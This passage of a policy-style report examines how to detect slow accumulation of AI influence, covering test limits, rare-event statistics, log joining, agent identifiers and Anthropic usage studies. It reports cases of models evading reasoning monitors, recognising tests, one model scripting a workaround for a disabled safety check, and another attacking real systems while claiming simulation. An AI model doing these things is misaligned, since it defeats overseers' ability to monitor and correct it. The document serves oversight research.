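If behaviour is not enough, testers can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which could in principle separate two agents that behave identically. But OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning and better at controlling what it writes. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the November successor is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. The post also quotes OpenAI's warning that a model could corrupt AI research through contributions that "may look like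 ordinary work". Testers also have no incriminating reasoning to find when people hand influence to a system that has no aim beyond bookkeeping.

### Tests with people over several weeks

Trust and dependence develop in the people who use AI, so perhaps testers should observe those people. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* that most safety tests score single responses, while many harms come from repeated use. They give the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, but together the replies could change how the student makes decisions and create emotional dependence.

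Ibrahim and colleagues want testers to state how they expect a model behaviour to affect people, then measure that effect using questionnaires and observations of what people do. Once a study confirms this link, developers could test for the behaviour cheaply, without new participants.

Before release, a developer could test the bookkeeping agent by recruiting 600 accountants, giving half of them the agent and the other half a version that asks for review more often, and planting errors in the entries. After ten weeks, the developer would have real evidence about trust, including how quickly people stop checking and whether the second version helps. "Undetectable in principle" is therefore too strong if it applies to all possible tests, though Williams and Scurrell apply it only to fixed scoring rules.

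A ten-week trial may give the wrong estimate of reliance after a year, even if Oberman's equation fits its data well. In the earlier illustration, reliance faded at 1% a week and reached 38% after ten weeks and 80% after a year. If it fades at 5% a week instead, it reaches 33% after ten weeks but only 50% after a year. A large enough trial could tell 38% from 33%, so the problem is partly sample size.

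Other changes would not appear in the trial. The accountants know that the agent will be gone in ten weeks, so none of them changes jobs because of it, and no company stops training people to replace them. The trial would also take too long. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so a ten-week trial of Fable 5 would have ended shortly before Fable 5.1 replaced it. The developer could release the model and let the trial continue, which would be a good idea, but the trial would then be a form of deployment monitoring.

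### How many sessions it takes to see a rare event

Some of what matters may be rare. Suppose that once in every 100,000 sessions an agent gives itself a permission that it does not need. If each session has a chance p of such an event, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

If an event has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in each session, a developer who runs 10,000 test sessions should expect 0.1 occurrences and has about a 90% chance of seeing none. If people then use the model for 10 million sessions a day, the event happens about 100 times a day.

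The table applies the same rate to other numbers of sessions, including the sizes of the two large tests above.

| Sessions | Expected events | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 4,100 (Anthropic's behavioural test) | 0.04 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 54,218 (OpenAI's replayed tasks) | 0.54 | 58% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 10 million (one day of use) | 100 | Practically zero |

A test that finds no events does not rule out many events after release. If 10,000 test sessions show none, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000 sessions. At 10 million sessions a day, that would still allow up to about 3,000 events daily.

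Instead of sampling at random, testers can choose scenarios that make a rare event more likely. If an event occurs once in 100,000 sessions and the chosen scenarios make it 100 times more common, 10,000 sessions will show about ten events and will almost never show none. Developers write difficult scenarios for this reason, and the method works well for failures they can imagine. It works less well when nobody knows what triggers the behaviour. Testers also learn little about scenarios nobody wrote by running one scenario many times.

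No testing budget would let a developer count, before release, permissions that customers have not yet granted. This differs from the problem of behaviours too rare to find in any feasible number of sessions, which Anthropic calls "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations". That limitation holds with a given testing budget, but a larger budget would reveal rarer behaviours. For example, 300,000 sessions would usually be enough to find an event that happens once in 100,000.

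Monitoring after release covers enough sessions to include the 100 daily events, but the monitor still has to find them among far more ordinary sessions. If it caught all of them but wrongly flagged one ordinary session in 1,000, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, and only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

### Changes after release

A pre-release test describes a model as it was on the day of the test. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that testers rely on the developer to freeze the model's weights before testing. If a model kept learning from its users, its weights would drift from the ones testers examined. For example, users who push back against a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from their satisfaction might slowly stop refusing. As of January 2026, frontier models did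 not learn this way at scale, and the Oxford group thought this change was still fairly distant.

The group distinguishes this kind of learning from memory, where the agent saves notes and looks them up later. People can delete a note that causes problems, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove one bad habit from a model's weights.

Today's agents are thus easier to correct than a model that never stops learning. But notes, tools and instructions also affect what an agent does. By December the bookkeeping agent has a year of notes and eleven permissions, and nobody tested the model with them. In a small example that Anthropic found internally, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script while an automatic safety check was out of service. The script would run any command added to a certain text file, so that the model could work around future outages. The model then saved this workaround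 as a "skill", a file of instructions for later use. A later session could start with the workaround even though the weights had not changed.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how an AI system could start out with mostly benign aims, pick up a dangerous one during unusually ambitious work, and pass it on to other copies through shared files. The system would not have had to deceive testers before release, because it did not yet have the dangerous aim. The author considered this quite unlikely for the models of the time, which were not reliable enough, stealthy enough or good enough at long-term planning, but expected the risk to grow.

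A company could deal with much of this by testing again later. In December, it could copy its agent, with all the notes and permissions, onto an isolated computer and run the developer's tests there. This seems well worth doing, at least for agents with a lot of access. But nobody can do it before release, because the notes and permissions do not exist yet.

### Models that recognise tests

A realistic test may still fail if the model realises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that in about 13% of cases the model, released in 2025, indicated that it thought it was being tested. More recently, Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and found remarks to this effect in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5.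 At the maximum setting, the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 50.6%. OpenAI reports that Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI findings quoted by thezvi. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that Mythos 5.1 was in line with its predecessors. Researchers who examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.1 found that it sometimes recognised a test without writing that it had. The same was true of Anthropic's Fable 5, so counts of written remarks probably understate how often models recognise tests. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be combined into a single trend.

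Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals in Sonnet 4.5 that they associated with artificial situations. The model then said much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more, although Transformer notes that it remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. OpenAI also accepts that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

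A model's remarks about being tested are not always reliable. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking systems on the real internet. Anthropic found that the model had clear evidence that the setting was real and that its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the record to make the real setting more obvious, the model still attacked. Testers therefore cannot get a fair sample of real behaviour just by discarding every session in which a model mentions a test, and they cannot assume that a model that misbehaves in a supposed simulation would behave well in a real setting.

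The most promising answer is to build tests out of real work, as OpenAI did with its 54,218 coding tasks. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation and had the new model produce only the last turn, with another model simulating the tools. When a judge model was asked to pick the genuine session, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra still remarked on being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. After OpenAI removed the tasks on which either model made such remarks, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Better engineering can apparently reduce the problem of models recognizing tests.

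Even a perfect replay would show only how a new model handles work that people have already given to an old one, with the old model's permissions and one turn at a time. A better replay would help against an influence-seeking agent that recognised tests, but the bookkeeping agent has nothing to conceal. It would behave the same way in the test and in the office, and the manager would still raise its limit.

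## Joining records across sessions, customers and companies

Suppose in December the bookkeeping agent pays an $1,800 freight bill without human approval. The developer's servers record the model's call to a payment tool, and the bookkeeping software vendor records a session. The bank records a transfer, perhaps without knowing that software ordered it. The company using the agent has a log of the $2,000 limit that allowed the payment. All four records may be accurate, but each has its own reference number, so nobody can easily tell that they concern the same bill.

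Joining two records means matching them by an identifier that appears in both. Calculating the figure of $900 million a month for 5,000 companies took a single multiplication because the companies were invented and identical. With real companies, someone would have to obtain 5,000 logs, work out which agents run on the same model, and avoid counting anything twice. Without those joins, each log can help one manager, but nobody can use the logs to tell whether AI systems hold more influence than they did a year ago. Getting from a single tool call to a figure for the whole economy takes five joins.

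### From tool calls to sessions

Many customers use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer and receive replies. The developer holds these requests, but it needs a session number to know which of them belong to the same piece of work. For example, a hundred payments might come from one agent or from a hundred agents making one payment each. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. Its researchers therefore studied nearly a million tool calls individually, using the context that came with each call, but could not reconstruct how the calls combined into longer sequences.

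Anthropic can follow a whole task in Claude Code, its own coding product, but people use it overwhelmingly for software. Even with session numbers for the API, Anthropic would see a request to pay but not the payment itself. It could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered went through, which the bank would know, or whether a person checked them afterwards, which the customer would know.

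Work that runs on several machines is harder to piece together because each machine may keep its own log. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, lists fragmented logging as a barrier. Agents can also start other agents. If the bookkeeping agent asks a purchasing agent to find a cheaper carrier, the two sessions stay unconnected unless one agent passes its session number to the other.

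### From sessions to one agent's history

The customer or its software vendor usually holds the session records. To join them, it needs an identifier that lasts as long as the accumulation does. It is not obvious what that identifier should refer to. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the agent configured with instructions and tools, the process running on a particular machine, and the authority someone has delegated. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. For example, the bookkeeping agent's developer replaced version 1 of the model with version 2, but the payment limit stayed the same.

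Records used to track accumulated influence should be organized by role. If the company retires agent 17 and gives agent 18 the same permissions, a log sorted by agent number starts over, although the bookkeeping software can still pay out $180,000 a month. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that investigators may have to combine the logs of two agents when one continues the work of the other. A field naming the agent's predecessor would make that much easier.

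Many companies do not even give each agent its own identifier. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Logs attribute the actions of five agents sharing one key to a single user, and those of an agent using the finance manager's password to the manager.

The records also have to be kept long enough to show slow accumulation. Chan and colleagues reported that some cloud providers offered business customers a no-logging option, and that Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. Logs kept for that long would cover only a small part of the year the bookkeeping agent took to reach its $2,000 limit.

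### From agents to one company's exposure

Only the company can see everything its agents are allowed to do, and the information is probably scattered among its finance, IT and personnel departments. To combine it, the company needs to know which bank account or computer system each permission gives access to. Otherwise it can overestimate or underestimate what the agents can do together. Suppose three agents may each pay out $180,000 a month from an account that holds $250,000. Their limits add up to $540,000, but they cannot spend more than $250,000 unless somebody tops up the account. The company could make the opposite mistake with an agent that may approve suppliers and another that may pay approved suppliers, because together they can pay anybody, which neither could do alone.

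The company may not have a full list of agents either. People at NIST's workshops complained that they did not know which AI systems staff were using, including on personal devices. Even the official agents may be hard to list together. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that vendors increasingly issue agent identifiers in their own formats.

A standard description of a grant would help here. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank proposed one in November 2026 for agents that deal with government services. The proposed fields mostly match those of the access log described earlier, but each grant would also record whom the agent acts for. Eichholtzer rated existing systems as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, but described the means of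 confirming that the action falls within the agent's authority as still "to be built".

### From companies to a total per model

A developer may not know which companies use its model, so it may be unable to combine their records. Our 5,000 companies buy their agent from a software vendor, so the developer may see only one large customer. The vendor knows the companies, the companies know their payment limits, and the developer knows when the model changes. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, describe several such arrangements. In one, Mistral develops a model, Microsoft hosts it, and other firms build applications on it. The host also processes the usage data, but its customers often expect it not to look at that data.

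Joining the records requires identifying the model version and whoever can update it, because these determine which agents could fail together. A vendor can make the version harder to identify by sending easy invoices to a cheap model and hard ones to a better model, so that two models share one payment limit. Outsiders would also have to take the vendor's word for which model is running. Developers publish model cards describing their models, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that these give no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one described.

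*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that organisations could agree to share warning signs across deployments even without a common identity system. If ten companies noticed that version 2 of a model kept asking for wider permissions, comparing their records would be a good way to catch a shared fault, but it would not measure the model's total influence across the companies.

### From models to the whole economy

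Nobody holds the data needed to join records across companies. Every developer and vendor would have to define unsupervised spending the same way, and they would need a shared ID number for each company so that a firm using two models with one bank account is not counted twice.

It would also be incomplete. If each of the five joins links 90% of the records it should, and the failures are unrelated, about 59% of the records reach the final figure. Steady coverage of 59% would be tolerable for tracking growth, but coverage can change. If it rises from 50% to 60% in a year because more companies adopt a standard format, the measured total rises by 20% even if no agent gained anything. If coverage falls because companies move their agents to private machines, the measured total could stay flat while the true total grows. Anyone who publishes such a figure should therefore also publish an estimate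 of its coverage.

### Agent identifiers and activity logs

Chan and colleagues' paper contains many current ideas for making these joins. They propose agent identifiers, which show certain parties that an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, in the stronger versions, which agent it is. An identifier could be a short header on the agent's request to a bank. If the bank and the company both store it, they can match the freight payment to the agent that made it. An "agent card" attached to the identifier could list the agent's permissions, tools and goals, and the people responsible for it.

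The paper also proposes activity logs, which the companies running agents and the providers of their tools would keep. Chan and colleagues wanted these partly because some effects of agents are delayed and spread thinly over many cases, so finding them may require years of records from many sources. Their third measure, real-time monitoring, would flag an agent that "exerts significant influence", for example by making a very large payment or running many other agents. This could catch a sudden jump in influence, but it would probably miss the bookkeeping agent, whose bills never exceeded $2,000.

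Some of the standards needed to identify agents now exist. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, identifies an agent by a web address that the agent controls, and an extension lets agents hold their own credentials, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, predates today's agents and is well established, but the specification for using it with OAuth, the usual system for giving one program limited access to another, is still a draft. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth works well when a person delegates to one agent but poorly when that agent delegates to another. They also found no standard that covers an agent's whole lifecycle.

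Standards bodies are working on the gaps. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. One session dealt with tracing delegation. In October NIST published ten principles under which every agent would have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and a record of its actions that it could not alter. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST accepts that current technology does not fully meet all ten. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on identity, said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when the institute begins this kind of project, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will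 form the basis of AI agents*.

Most of this work is about security, and a secure identifier may be poorly suited to keeping a history. Engineers like credentials that expire quickly because they limit the damage from theft. An agent that gets a new credential every hour uses 8,760 in a year. A bank needs only the current one to decide whether to accept a payment, but somebody reconstructing the agent's year needs a lasting identifier that links them all. An agent can have both, and adding the lasting identifier now would be much easier than adding it after millions of agents are in use.

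### Who would add it up

Identifiers make it possible to join records, but some organisation also has to want the combined total. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is an obvious candidate. In its March 2026 report, Rao and colleagues examined the obstacles to monitoring AI after release. They held three workshops in 2025, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted their findings into six kinds of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. They found that developers, hosts and application providers each have only part of the information, and that agent identifiers are not yet standardised. These findings are mostly practitioners' views rather than measurements, and the literature review stopped in June 2025, but they match what Anthropic found when it tried to study its own API.

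To keep the project manageable, Rao and colleagues limited it to monitoring an AI system and the components it interacts with directly. They left out measures of the wider AI ecosystem, such as adoption and the diffusion of models. That scope is reasonable for finding out whether a product works, but detecting slow accumulation also requires the last two joins. A bookkeeping agent can pass all six kinds of monitoring in every company while the number of companies using it and the size of their grants keep rising.

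Stein and colleagues argue that governments should combine information on which sectors use which models, how people use the applications, and what harm follows. Companies have little incentive to share what they know, and the outside groups that did most of the monitoring in 2024 had little access. They mention that the combined information might reveal that many employers screen job applicants with the same few systems, which could spread one system's bias across those employers. This is the problem of common control, which no single employer could discover.

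They also list data that governments could start requesting, such as how much work models do in each industry and how many minutes a month a model's host is out of service. The downtime figures could be especially useful because an outage at a large host is an unplanned outage test. A government that knew when the outage happened could check how much work stopped in each industry.

But nothing on the list is a grant. The amount of work a model does measures use, and an agent with a $500 limit may process as many invoices as one with a $2,000 limit. A statistical office could fill this gap with a survey. Stein and colleagues note that the US Census Bureau already asks businesses about their use of AI, and that a 2017 law lets Britain's statistics office require businesses to answer. Two more questions might be enough to start: how much could AI systems pay out in a month without anyone's approval,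 and how long would it take to give their work back to people? Each company would join its own records before answering. The answers would be rough, and many companies would have to guess at the second, but a survey seems to be the quickest way to get a first estimate. If the office also asked which models each company uses, it could look for common control.

Any minimum size for reporting should apply to a model's total across all the companies that use it. Chan and colleagues cite the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator that collects the identities of large traders so that it can add up their accounts across different brokers. Its threshold applies to the trader. If AI rules instead exempted each company whose agents could pay out less than $1 million a month, all 5,000 companies in the example would be exempt, at $180,000 each.

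### Privacy, cost, secrecy and private copies

Joined records can reveal a lot about people. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents do many things for their users, information about the agents may amount to information about the users. Removing names may not be enough to hide who a user is. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of an agent's actions could identify its user. Stein and Dunlop (2024) write in *Safe beyond sale* that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom.

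These are strong reasons not to collect conversations, but counting grants does not require conversation data. A record that a company's agent may pay bills up to $2,000 contains nothing that anyone typed. Chan and colleagues also suggest prioritizing business uses over personal ones and publishing totals with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell with much confidence whether any one company is included.

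The strength of the protection depends on a number ε. Whatever total appears, it is at most e^ε times as likely with a given company in the data as without it. If each company's figure is capped at $1 million, the usual method adds noise with a typical size of

$1 million / ε.

With ε = 1, a single total is off by about $1 million. Tracking slow growth requires a new total every month, and the privacy losses add up, so keeping ε at 1 for the whole year adds about $12 million of noise to each monthly total. On a total of $900 million, that is a negligible error of 1.3%. On a total for three banks, which could be at most $3 million, the noise would hide the total. Similarly, the privacy rules in Anthropic's study exclude groups of tasks that only a few customers perform. A regulator might need confidential access to find out whether a model held great influence in a few important places.

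Storing every record is expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank that uses agents to check new clients, where logging every reasoning step and tool call would be impractical. They recommend sampling, as network engineers do when they log one packet in every thousand, and monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily.

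Both ideas need adjusting to detect slow accumulation. An agent with a $500 limit would start in the lightest tier, so by the time it looked important, its early history would be missing. If a company keeps a random one in a thousand tool calls, the chance of keeping both calls in any given pair is about one in a million, which makes it nearly impossible to reconstruct a session. The company would do better to sample agents and keep everything those agents do.

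Records of permissions take far less storage than records of actions. With eleven permissions each, the 5,000 agents have 55,000 permissions in December. If each agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day, they make about 1.8 billion calls a year. A complete record of money and access is therefore practical even where a complete record of behaviour is not. Trust is harder to record, because measuring it requires knowing whether reviewers opened the documents they approved.

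Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since competitors could use figures on who uses AI, and where, to see which markets are still open. Stein and colleagues reply that publishing some of this might be good for competition. Stein and Dunlop point out that card companies already send anonymised payment data to Britain's statistics office, which publishes it for research. When Stein and Dunlop wrote in 2024, AI companies had declined to commit to sharing such information voluntarily. Even if some did now, they might not be typical, so a legal requirement would give a better estimate.

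Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. Many users run them on computers rented from a cloud provider, which still has some data. But a company could run its bookkeeping agent on a machine in its own office, where neither the developer nor a cloud provider would see it. One participant in NIST's workshops called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

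The agent still has to pay its bills through a bank. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and other service providers could require an identifier before dealing with any agent, wherever it runs. An agent could avoid this by using the bank's website as a person would. The rule could also give too much power to whoever certifies the identifiers, so Chan and colleagues are interested in voluntary standards and free, open-source tools for issuing them. A survey would also reach the company, since the finance manager knows about the agent even if no outsider does. Private copies reduce the risk of common control in one way, because the developer cannot change them all overnight with an update. They still share any faults that were in the model when people downloaded it.

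### What outsiders can see

For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts and identified twelve traces that might help people without access to any of these logs detect an AI system operating beyond human control. In one of their two scenarios, which is close to the bookkeeping case, an institution deploys an agent legitimately and the agent gradually goes beyond what its operators intended. The researchers rated each trace for feasibility and value, but these ratings are judgements, since nobody has a confirmed case to test them on.

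Public code is one of the easier traces of AI use to collect. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Anyone can repeat a count like this without asking an AI developer for data, but it covers only work that people do in public, and few companies publish their accounts.

Cloud providers can see much more. Bollinger and colleagues think the most reliable place to look is traffic to the companies that run large models, because a small number of providers handle most of the advanced reasoning that agents do. A provider could notice a sudden increase in a customer's agents, and Chan and colleagues suggest that it could then ask for proof that the customer is monitoring them. But the traffic would barely change if a manager raised a payment limit. Providers will also see less as more agents run on local machines.

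Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources can complement inside data but not replace it. They also found that people tend to check agents less as the agents prove useful, and outsiders have almost no way to see this.

Public bodies are a partial exception, because they often have to publish budgets and contracts. Bollinger and colleagues rate these records easy to obtain and of medium value. If a town council renews the contract for its bookkeeping agent three times without inviting other bids, and its budget no longer includes a clerk's salary, a local journalist could reasonably suspect that the council would struggle to do without the agent. The journalist could then ask how long it would take to hire and train a replacement.

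## What usage data has shown so far

AI developers can see much more of how people use AI than a local journalist can, because people's requests pass through their servers. Anthropic has published several studies of these requests. Merlin Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, instead counted the tools that people download for their agents. Each of these studies measures something close to one of the four forms of accumulated influence, though none was designed to measure it.

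### How to study conversations without reading them

Anthropic would need a huge staff to read millions of conversations, and many contain private information. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that has language models do the reading instead. Suppose Anthropic wants to know what tasks people bring to Claude. Clio works in six steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of the task, leaving out names and other private details. Software counts simpler facts, such as the number of messages.
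2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorts them into clusters.
3. Clio discards every cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A model reads examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, such as "match supplier invoices to purchase orders".
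5. Another model checks the summaries for private details. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such systems, the model scores each summary from 1, if it contains names or other direct identifiers, to 5, if it contains only general details. Clio removes the clusters that fail.
6. Clio groups the clusters into broader categories, and researchers see the titles, summaries and counts.

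Researchers can change the question in the first step and ask, for example, how much a user seems to depend on Claude.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated almost 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer could easily afford to repeat it monthly and look for changes.

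Clio has already found one pattern that no single conversation could have revealed. Many accounts were asking Claude for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated operation and removed it. This is an encouraging precedent, because slow accumulation of AI influence would also consist of many unremarkable events. But Clio covers only conversations, not what people do afterwards, so it is better suited to studying people's trust in AI than AI's influence over money.

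### Trust: how much people let an agent do unseen

Anthropic's February 2026 study, which had difficulty linking API requests, also examined Claude Code sessions. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent, Claude, in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

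One explanation is that as people get used to the agent, they stop checking its actions and notice only the mistakes that get in their way. Anthropic prefers a more reassuring explanation, in which experienced users watch the work as a whole and step in when something looks wrong, as a good manager does instead of approving every email an employee sends.

The interruptions are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they add context or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns. Whether that is enough depends on how many turns needed correcting.

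The bookkeeping agent's manager had the same problem and could not interpret the reviewer's low correction rate until someone rechecked the entries. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar check for coding. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one request for approval with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

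The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But people approve 97% of requests to take individual actions in ordinary use too. They are much more critical of Claude's plans, and reject 39% of them. Approving individual actions was apparently weak oversight, so people lose less than one might expect when they give it up, though this does not show that interrupting works better.

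The rise from 20% to 40% may also exaggerate how much individual people changed. The comparison covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to use auto-approval from the start. Researchers could check this by comparing their first 50 sessions with their latest 50.

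### The gap between ability and autonomy

The median Claude Code turn stayed near 45 seconds over several months, ranging from 40 to 55. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anyone who tracked only the median would have missed this increase. New users, who tend to give the agent less freedom, were joining quickly and probably held the median down.

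The longest turns grew steadily longer, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. This suggests the increase came partly from people trusting the agent with more ambitious work. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic thinks this may be because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found other seasonal patterns, such as a surge in tax questions around filing deadlines. A few months of growth could therefore be partly seasonal.

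Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile for how long the model ran was about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that these figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is based on the time a person would need, and a model might do five hours of human work in twenty minutes.

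Usage data from Anthropic's own staff provides somewhat better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff were giving the agent more freedom and getting better results, though improvements in the models probably explain part of this.

If the overhang is real, AI systems could gain much more influence without becoming more capable. The developer can also close part of the gap by changing a single default setting. Starting on 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, except where users or administrators had fixed another setting. In this mode, a second AI system checks each action and blocks risky ones, so the user no longer has to approve each action. In October, Anthropic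 announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

Auto mode may well be safer than manual approval. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of dangerous commands in the experiment.

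If auto mode works, there will be fewer harmful actions, but the agent's accumulated influence can still grow because people will act on more of its work without checking it. The new default also makes it harder to continue the February study. Before August, users had to choose to stop approving actions, so the auto-approval rate was some evidence of their trust. The rate now depends largely on how many people keep Anthropic's default.

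### Who makes the decisions

An agent that runs for an hour on precise instructions has less influence than one that spends ten minutes deciding what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring this difference than run time does. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

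Claude took about 8 actions per prompt when users made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do.

Claude also did more per prompt for people who understood the task well, taking about 12 actions for experts and five for novices. An "expert" here is someone who knows the subject, such as an accountant who has never written a program but can specify exactly how the accounts should balance. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. This fits the reassuring explanation of auto-approval, since the people best able to direct the agent also let it do the most between instructions.

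The study covers only interactive sessions, where a person is giving instructions. Anthropic describes the other sessions as a substantial share of activity. An agent that runs on a nightly schedule may have nobody present to make decisions, so the study's averages leave out the sessions where people probably have the least control.

### One company that uses agents heavily

Anthropic has also studied its own workforce, which is not representative of the typical company but may show where others are heading. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that, by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The ratio was 19 to one in the company's research organisations, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

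The agents do less work than their hours suggest. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If the six hours include this waiting, the agents are active for about 1.2 hours per employee hour.

AI agents produce more than people can check. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that non-technical employees would need half their work week just to read everything their agents write. These employees have to trust some of the output unread or use the agents less. Many staff now build tools to monitor their agents. Work of this kind, which includes setting up and directing AI systems, grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring.

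Unlike the Claude Code comparison, the study followed the same 192 engineers before and after they adopted coding agents, and compared them with 74 who did not. New hires therefore could not have caused the increase in output. The researchers could use the same design to study trust by checking how much agent-written code each engineer reads from month to month.

Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic calculated it from internal work records and plans to publish regular updates, which would let readers follow how much responsibility one company gives to AI in work that shapes future models.

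In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of those each week. Anthropic says the monitoring is also meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, but a pattern spread over thousands of ordinary transcripts could easily be missing from the 50 that people see.

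### Access: the tools and permissions people give agents

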